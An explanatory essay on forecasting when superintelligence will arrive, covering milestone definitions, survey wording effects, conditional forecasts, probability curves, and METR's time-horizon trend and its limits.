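# Short AI timelines: forecasting the probability of superintelligence by a fixed date

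## What is being forecast when someone gives odds on superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that level or a lower one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people in every intellectual activity and be the last invention they needed to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in 2014 under the name superintelligence, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts.

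Early attempts to predict when superintelligence would arrive were coarse. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni that offered only four answers: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Forecasters now increasingly give a probability for a fixed date a few years off. In November, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

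The forecast "There is a 30% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029" is usable only if it specifies an event, a date and a condition. Otherwise, two people could both say 30% and expect quite different futures. "Superintelligence" might mean a system that outclasses Nobel laureates at everything, or one that does most office work well. The date could refer to the day a company finishes training the system, the day the company announces it, or the day most experts agree that it is superintelligent. The 30% may or may not allow for the chance that governments stop the work first.

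Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before putting a probability on the prediction, so that events could prove the prediction true or false.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) because people define it differently. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead sets out a series of narrower milestones.

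The least demanding milestone is the automated coder (AC), a coding AI that a leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to lose one or the other. The formal test is a thought experiment in which the company, as it is today, gets the AI, sends all its human coders home, and lets the AI use 5% of its computing power. The AI is an AC if the work goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. Because the comparison is with engineers working without AI, a company with an AC could still find some human coders worth paying.

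The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR must qualify as an AC and also have "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Its taste must match that of a research staff in which everyone is as good as the best person there.

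Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work, not only the kinds done inside an AI company. To pass the test, the system must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

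ASI has the same test with a higher bar, and the difficulty is to say how much higher. The group's answer is that ASI stands twice as far above the best human as the best human stands above the median professional. It spells out the arithmetic for AI researchers and carries it over to other fields. Measure each level of skill, *s*, in standard deviations from the median, and require that

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)].

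If the best person in some field is 5 standard deviations above the median, an ASI is 15 above it. On a normal curve, roughly one person in 10<sup>50</sup> would reach that level of skill, so the definition relies on a hypothetical unlimited supply of people from parallel Earths. "The median professional" is also hypothetical. It means the median among everyone who sat the SAT, the American college entrance test, if they had all trained for the job. Otherwise a small, highly selected profession would set a different bar from a large one.

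This defines "much better than the best humans", but nobody could carry out the measurement. Anyone settling a bet on ASI will rely on judgement or on what the system visibly does.

A system that reaches one milestone has usually reached the earlier ones too. An ASI is also a TED-AI, so the odds on ASI by some date can't exceed the odds on TED-AI by the same date. The figure of 35% to 65% is for TED-AI, so it overstates the odds on superintelligence. How much it overstates them depends on the length of takeoff, the period between an earlier milestone and superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's simulations of the period from SAR to ASI, outcomes range from reaching ASI within months to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out until more computing power arrives. The group also describes its model's step from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough, so the forecasts for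 TED-AI and ASI are much less precise than the definitions.

### Older targets and looser words

The large surveys of AI researchers use a different target. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider whether machines could do the tasks, not whether they would be adopted, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

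HLMI is hard to place on the ladder. It is stricter than ASI in one way, because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house. But it requires a much lower level of performance, since machines only have to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. It could come before or after superintelligence, depending on how quickly robotics advances.

Respondents to the same survey also forecast "full automation of labour", reached when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. But the combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption",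 and that the other question followed several about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instructions. Whatever the cause, changing the wording moved the answer by about 70 years, so a forecast date is hard to interpret without the exact question.

The meaning of HLMI can vary even within one report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes HLMI in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person. Both definitions come from surveys, and the second is far easier to meet.

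"AGI" is defined even less consistently. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in the forecasting literature and industry discussion. In OpenAI's charter, it means systems that can do "most economically valuable work". Another approach gives AI a set of tests adapted from human psychology and reports a percentage score; GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Company leaders also use their own phrases, such as the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes about. Quartz explains this as millions of systems smarter than Nobel laureates and working at machine speed. That sounds like something between TED-AI and ASI, but it comes with no test, so people could use the same evidence to declare a forecast of it right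 or wrong.

### Existing, in use, and felt

Even when people agree on which capability they mean, much confusion remains because they may be dating different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states.

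A technology can exist for a long time before it has large effects. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable AI might also help with its own deployment, so the history of electricity is a weak guide. But the gap between existence and effects explains some apparent disagreements. AI researchers usually forecast existence and economists usually forecast effects. Sarma and colleagues note that someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major impact on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

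The AI Futures Project's milestones all concern whether a system exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters, adds other conditions to its definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. This definition requires less raw ability than TED-AI, but the availability and cost requirements each push the date later, and the vote could push it later still if the panel is slow to agree.

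### If nobody slows down

A forecast also depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do about AI. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project was unclear about this. Its documents implied that its numbers allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. It then decided that all its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, because it considered this more informative than guessing how much slowing there will be. In November, Lifland and colleagues worded the condition as "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is slightly different, because a war that cut off the supply of chips would not be a deliberate slowdown. Under the November wording, a forecast that missed because of such a war would still count as wrong.

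An unconditional forecast has to weigh the politics as well:

P(ASI by 2029) = P(no slowdown) × P(ASI by 2029, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(ASI by 2029, given a slowdown).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 30% in the earlier sentence holds only if nobody slows down AI development, and that a slowdown has a one-in-three chance of happening and would cut the odds to 6%. The unconditional probability is then ⅔ × 30% + ⅓ × 6%, or 22%. A newspaper could report either 30% or 22% as the chance of superintelligence by the same date.

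The likelihood of a slowdown was in dispute in late 2026. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning companies should give safety work and outside testing time to catch up. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman agreeing. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

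The size of the slowdown matters as much as its likelihood. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying on its own, would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a single training run would mean a delay of two or three days. These are medians from wide distributions. For a deadline at the end of 2029, delays of this size would leave the conditional and unconditional odds nearly the same. For a deadline only 13 months away, a four-month delay could matter a lot. An international halt lasting years would make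 the conditional odds nearly useless for predicting what will happen.

Forecasters still have good reason to state the condition. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what happens otherwise, and a forecast that already assumes their decision can't help them make it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts built around such conditional questions for a similar reason, since an official can't tell from a bare 20% whether any given action would change it. But conditional forecasts are harder to score. If a slowdown happens, the forecast lapses and nobody learns whether it was any good, and people may disagree about whether a slowdown was "substantial".

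### Hard cases

An AI might prove famous theorems but miscount the objects in a photograph. Mathematics used to look like the last thing AI would master. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave even odds that AI could solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. That is later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI by definition includes this ability. By September 2026 there was a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, and Alberto cites it as the clearest sign of how far ahead the top two American AI companies are.

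This system is not HLMI, which requires every task. Whether it is TED-AI depends on how many remote jobs it fails at because of its poor vision. A system can fail at 5% of remote jobs, and at any number of puzzles that no job involves, and still qualify, but a great many remote jobs require someone to read charts, drawings or screens. The theorems therefore do not settle whether it is TED-AI, and they are only moderate evidence of how well it does other work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts disagree about whether the recent gains in reasoning will carry over beyond mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence comes from. Even within mathematics, Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all* that the creative core of the subject is conceptual discovery and understanding, and that proving theorems is only part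 of it.

Suppose a company has a system that would pass the ASI test but does not release it. Superintelligence has then arrived by the AI Futures Project's definitions, but by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition even AGI has not, because nobody can buy the system. This is a plausible case. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. With a similar delay, a system finished in November 2029 would reach the public in March 2030, and a correct forecast for the end of 2029 would look wrong until then. For a question about danger, the unreleased system should count, since it can do harm or speed up research before anyone outside the company has used it. But the forecaster then needs to say who will check whether such a system exists. Amodei has also proposed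 giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the companies, which would help.

The last case is a system that excels only at AI research, which is a SAR. If it outdoes the best human researchers by the double gap described above, the AI Futures Project calls it a superintelligent AI researcher, a separate level between SAR and TED-AI. It is not ASI, because one field is not virtually all cognitive tasks. It does satisfy one of the eight meanings of AGI that Sarma and colleagues list, the one that concerns automating AI research and development. People who expect a very fast takeoff have some reason to equate this system with ASI, since they expect it to build ASI within months. But that prediction could fail, and a definition that assumes it excludes the possibility that the research system stalls first.

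### Who makes these forecasts, and for whom

The forecasters have varied backgrounds. At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, and forecasters with strong records on other subjects. Academic surveys reach thousands of researchers, most of whom do not forecast for a living. The heads of AI companies, who see unreleased systems before anyone else and have a financial interest in AI, also make forecasts.

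Their audience is officials setting policy, investors, and laboratory leaders planning research. For these people, the next one to five years differ in kind from the 2040s, because most of the decisions that would apply in the near term have already been made or are under discussion. Some leaders of AI companies predict AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues write that if these leaders are right, governments would have to radically compress much of their preparation or events might overtake it, and a yearly review of AI progress would be too slow to inform decisions. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

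## What does a probability by a fixed date say that a median year does not?

An official who has to act before 2030 needs to know the chance that superintelligence arrives before then. Forecasters often give a median date instead, the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived. The median does not determine the probability of arrival by any earlier date. Two forecasters with the same median can give probabilities of arrival within the next three years that differ by a factor of nine. A forecaster with a later median may even think early arrival more likely than one with an earlier median does.

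### One curve, several summaries

A complete forecast of an arrival date is a curve. Let *T* be the unknown time until the milestone arrives, counted from today. The cumulative distribution function, *F*(*t*), is the probability that it has arrived by time *t*:

*F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*).

The curve starts at zero and can only rise or stay level. A fixed-horizon probability is its height at a chosen date. The median is the date when the height reaches 50%, so it is one point on the curve. Lifland and colleagues recall that in August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. That forecast was both a median and a fixed-horizon probability.

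The mode is the most likely date. It is the time *t* at which *f*(*t*), the slope of the curve *F*, is highest.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the milestone arrives, given that it has not arrived yet:

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / [1 − *F*(*t*)].

Suppose a forecaster puts 90% on the milestone arriving before 2035 and 5% on it arriving during 2035. Arrival in 2035 is then unlikely, but the hazard for that year, meaning the chance of arrival if the milestone hasn't arrived by the time the year begins, is high. It is 50%, because 2035 accounts for 5 of the remaining 10 percentage points.

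A forecaster can also work the other way, from hazards to the curve. Getting through several years without the milestone means getting through each of them in turn, so the yearly chances multiply:

1 − *F*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ),

where *h*₁ is the chance of arrival in the first year, *h*₂ the chance in the second year if the first passed without it, and so on. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson, builds a forecast of AGI in this way. Davidson used only the effort going into AI (the years spent, the number of researchers and the computing power) and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. The central estimate, according to an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, was an 8% chance by 2036. Spread evenly, that is a hazard of about half a percent a year. The method can also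 express a belief such as "not in the next six years, but after that we don't know", by setting the hazard to zero for six years.

### Three forecasters with the same median

Imagine three forecasters who all put the median eight years away. One of them thinks the hazard is constant, so that every year without the milestone ends with the same chance of getting it in the next. Then

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/8</sup>,

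and the chance within three years is 23%.

The other two use a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. Then

*F*(*t*) = Φ( ln(*t*/8) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ, the log standard deviation, sets how wide the uncertainty is. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 3 and 22 years from now. With σ = 0.5, it lies between 5 and 13 years.

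| Chance of arrival within | Constant hazard | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Lognormal, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 2% | 0.002% |
| 3 years | 23% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 5 years | 35% | 32% | 17% |
| 8 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 82% | 82% | 97% |
| *Most likely time* | *now* | *2.9 years* | *6.2 years* |

The forecasts differ most at the early dates, which are the ones that matter to someone with a near deadline. Someone who knows only that all three forecasters give a median of eight years can't tell whether the chance within three years is nearly one in four or one in forty.

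The choice between the curves depends on what the forecaster thinks is delaying superintelligence. A constant hazard suits something that could turn up on any day, such as a lucky discovery. It probably overstates the odds for the next few months, since a company would first have to train and test the system. The narrow lognormal suits a project with a known amount of work left. It gives only a 2.5% chance of arrival within three years and a 2.5% chance of arrival after 21 years, so anyone who uses it for superintelligence is claiming to know a great deal about when it will arrive.

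Real forecasts are usually much wider. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for "transformative" AI, which roughly means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival within three years. That is four times the probability under the narrow lognormal, even though his median is four years later.

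### Why the most likely year comes before the median

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that answers given in years have a lower limit, because an arrival can't happen before today, but no upper limit.

Uncertainty about speed adds to the lopsidedness. Suppose the remaining work would take eight years at the expected pace. At twice that pace it would finish in four years, four years sooner than expected, but at half the pace it would take sixteen, eight years longer than expected. Progress that feeds on itself strengthens this effect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

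Half of the probability falls in the short stretch of years before the median, and the other half spreads over a long stretch after it. The years before the median therefore usually get more probability each, and the peak, which marks the most likely date, falls among them. On a lognormal curve, the peak is at the median multiplied by e<sup>−σ²</sup>, so greater uncertainty (a larger σ) brings the most likely date closer even if the median stays the same. It also makes that date a worse guide, because the probability of arrival by then is only Φ(−σ), which is 31% for σ = 0.5 and 16% for σ = 1.

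Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, as Ord described it in spring 2026, had this shape. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and there was a 10% chance that the date lay beyond 2050. Ord also divided the curve by US presidential terms, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. A White House adviser could have used the 28%, but could not have guessed it from "2030". (Kokotajlo has since moved to much earlier dates.)

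In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which became the best-known date in this field. They explained in a note added that November that 2027 had been their most likely year, or mode, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that some newspapers later compared the old mode with newer figures of a different kind.

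*Clarifying* also distinguishes the median from the similar-looking date a model produces when every input is set to its median. Suppose superintelligence requires two consecutive stages, each with a constant hazard and a median of four years. The medians add up to eight years, but the chance of finishing both stages within eight years is only 40%, and the true median is 9.7 years. This is because either stage could overrun by decades, while finishing early can save at most four years on each. Someone who adds a median for automated coding to a median takeoff length and calls the total "my median for ASI" makes this mistake, although the error shrinks, and can even reverse, if fast progress in the first stage goes with fast progress in the second.

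The mean date is even less useful than the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents gave the number of years until full automation of labour was 50% likely. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the median answer is 70 years, but the mean is about 784,000 because a few people entered enormous numbers.

### The chance that it never comes

*F*(*t*) may never reach 100%. A forecaster may think that superintelligence might be impossible, or that civilisation might collapse or permanently ban it first. If *q* is the probability that superintelligence never arrives, *F*(*t*) levels off at 1 − *q*.

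Suppose the earlier forecaster, with a constant hazard and a median of eight years, now decides there is a 20% chance that superintelligence never comes, but leaves the forecast unchanged for the case where it does. The chance within three years falls from 23% to 18%, and the median moves from 8 years to 11.3. The old and new forecasts are close for a decision about the next three years, even though their medians are far apart.

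If *q* is above 50%, there is no median date. A person who gave 55% to "never" and kept the same curve for the remaining 45% would still give a 10% chance to superintelligence within three years. But their only possible answer for a median would be "never", so they might well be grouped with people who dismiss the idea of superintelligence entirely. Some of the enormous numbers in the 2023 survey may have come from respondents who wanted to answer "never" but could only enter a number of years.

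The Forecasting Research Institute partly addresses this by asking its panel for the probability that AGI, as its members will judge it, arrives before 2100. Most of its experts expect that it will. A 2100 cut-off still groups someone who expects AGI in 2150 with someone who thinks it impossible, but that hardly matters for short timelines.

### Getting the odds for 2029 from published percentiles

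Most forecasters do not publish a full probability curve. Scott Alexander published three points from his in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, in June 2026. He gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By AGI he meant AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

A footnote makes these numbers conditional on there being no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. According to a second footnote, attached to the 2027 figure, Alexander's views had not changed since *AI 2027*. That footnote doesn't specify whether "by 2027" means by the start or the end of the year. Readers who proposed bets in the comments on Astral Codex Ten took it to mean the end, and the calculations below use the end of the year for all three dates.

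The published points show only that the probability by the end of 2029 lies between 25% and 50%. Any more precise figure depends on how one interpolates between those points.

The simplest way to estimate the chance by the end of 2029 is to draw a straight line between the chances for the end of 2027 and the end of 2034. The end of 2029 is two-sevenths of the way along, so the chance is 25% + (2/7 × 25%), or 32%.

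Another way is to fit a lognormal curve to the same two points, counting from the day of the post. This gives 36% for the end of 2029, because the lognormal climbs faster just after 2027 and slower towards 2034. But the curve reaches only 63% by the end of 2045, whereas Alexander gives 75%. Fitting it to the two later points instead gives 24% for the end of 2029, which is impossible because Alexander already gives 25% for two years earlier.

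A lognormal has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found the same problem in the standard analysis of the researcher surveys, which fits a gamma distribution, also a two-parameter curve, to three answers from each person. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, and the combined result for the whole survey barely changed. In a single person's forecast, though, no other respondents average out the error.

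The unclear wording affects the estimate about as much as the choice of curve does. If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, and the other dates are read the same way, the straight line gives 36% for the end of 2029 and the lognormal gives 42%.

Even so, three points are far better than one. Someone who knew only Alexander's median and applied the table's three curves would get 25%, 19% or 4% for the end of 2029, all of which are too low. Alexander puts a quarter of the probability into the first year and a half, about 16 percentage points a year, and then less than 4 points a year until 2034. This may be because Alexander doesn't know how AI will progress once it is doing much of the research on itself, and thinks progress could "fizzle out completely" for lack of computing power or "go vertical". A forecaster who takes both outcomes seriously will put a lot of probability in the next few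 years and have a long tail.

The percentiles also conflict with Alexander's "modal scenario", in which AGI arrives in 2031. If 2027 alone has a 12.5% probability, 2031 could be the most likely year only if it had more than half of the total probability between 2028 and 2034. The scenario makes more sense as a typical story than as a forecast of the most likely year.

Alexander gives separate odds for the gap between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields: a 25% chance that it lasts less than one year, 50% less than four years, and 75% less than ten. This milestone is close to ASI but somewhat easier, since a different system could lead in each field. If we join the points with straight lines and assume that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029 is about 11%. That assumption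 makes the figure too low. Alexander lists AI improving itself as a reason for both an early AGI and a short gap, so the two tend to occur together.

### Deadlines and moving windows

In December 2026, "before 2030" and "within three years" cover almost the same period. A year later, "within three years" runs to December 2030, while "before 2030" leaves only two years.

The forecaster with the constant hazard can say "23% within three years" every December until superintelligence appears, without contradiction, even though their probability of it arriving before 2030 keeps shrinking. Such a forecast is therefore hard to check unless someone has recorded its date. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within the next five years. Counted from then, the five years end in April 2030. Someone who repeats "within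 five years" in December 2026 moves the deadline to December 2031, 20 months later.

The surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. Half the respondents answer questions with a fixed number of years, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 or 40 years. They give later forecasts than respondents who are asked to name a year for a fixed probability. "Within ten years" meant by 2026 in the 2016 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey. To find out whether researchers changed their minds about a particular year, an analyst has to fit curves to the answers from both surveys and compare the curves.

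A fixed deadline makes a change of mind easy to see. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises the probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Because the event and the deadline stayed the same, the near doubling reflects a changed view of AI, not the passage of time. The paper also cautions that these guesses are unstable on reflection.

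Probabilities for two dates also give the chance that an event happens between them if it hasn't happened by the first. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. If "somewhat under 50%" means 40%, "surprising but not shocking" means a 25% chance, and anything close to a SAR counts as one, then the chance of a SAR is 40% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2028. If 2027 ends without one, the chance of a SAR in 2028 is therefore 35/60, or 58%, which is higher than the 40% for 2027.

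## How do forecasters turn a trend into a date?

Most probability curves for advanced AI start from a trend in something people can already measure. The forecaster chooses a measure of AI progress, works out how fast it is growing, and decides what value of it counts as the milestone. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the time left is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*M*\* / *M*₀),

where *d* is the doubling time, *M*₀ is today's value and *M*\* is the threshold. If the threshold is a thousand times today's value, that is about ten doublings, and a doubling time of four months puts the milestone 40 months away.

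Because of the logarithm, an error in the threshold changes the date much less than a proportional error in the doubling time. A forecaster who sets the threshold twice as high as it should be is wrong by one doubling, or four months, while one who uses a doubling time twice as long as the true one is wrong by 40 months.

The best trends concern programming and AI research, so forecasters usually use them to date the automated coder (AC). To date superintelligence, which would come later, they must separately estimate how long takeoff lasts.

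### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the average of the successful times (a geometric mean) is the task's length. METR then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

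P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>β</sup>].

*H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half. β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *H* / 4<sup>1/β</sup>, which is always shorter and can be much shorter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours and its 80% horizon at one hour.

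A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer.

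METR published the first trend in March 2025 and revised it the following January with a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks | Growth per year, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

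(The models from before 2023 kept their old scores, so the two figures in the first row are not independent.)

With ten doublings to go, the milestone is more than five years away at the slowest of these rates and less than two and a half years away at the fastest. Changing the tasks also made the line steeper, even though the models were the same. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

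The date depends on which stretch of the trend a forecaster extends. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the fast pace since 2024 to companies scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark). Companies could scale it up quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but they can't keep up that rate once it uses a large share. The post therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes choosing a forecast between the slower and faster trends. The longest horizon in January was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a bit under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster trend was real. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

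That estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the revised set as "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Todd had guessed 40 hours for Mythos from its scores on other tests, but the longest task in the set takes 30 hours.

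The choice of statistics also starts to matter near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one curve-fitting mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more robust than the estimated horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would move a milestone's forecast date by only about five months, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings and each doubling takes 131 days.

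*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady line is less reassuring because, once METR has assumed a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically land on the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 (about 4 minutes) and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 (about 40). Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore have come from the way time horizons are measured. The later growth, from 40 minutes to many hours, can't be explained this way.

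The threshold is the weakest part of the method. In the forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each had to choose the 80% horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the AC. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose ten years to allow for the ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real work. No measurement would have shown which threshold was right. The two differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which comes to 28 months at the 4.5-month doubling time they were using.

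### A curve that reaches infinity

The same forecast gave about 40% weight to exponential growth and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model and its code and objected most strongly to the superexponential curve.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

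4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) / 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> approaches zero and the total approaches 45 months. The AI's horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, regardless of its initial length, and passes any threshold the forecaster picked by then. titotal pointed out that an AI starting with a one-nanosecond horizon would still pass a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the actual code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

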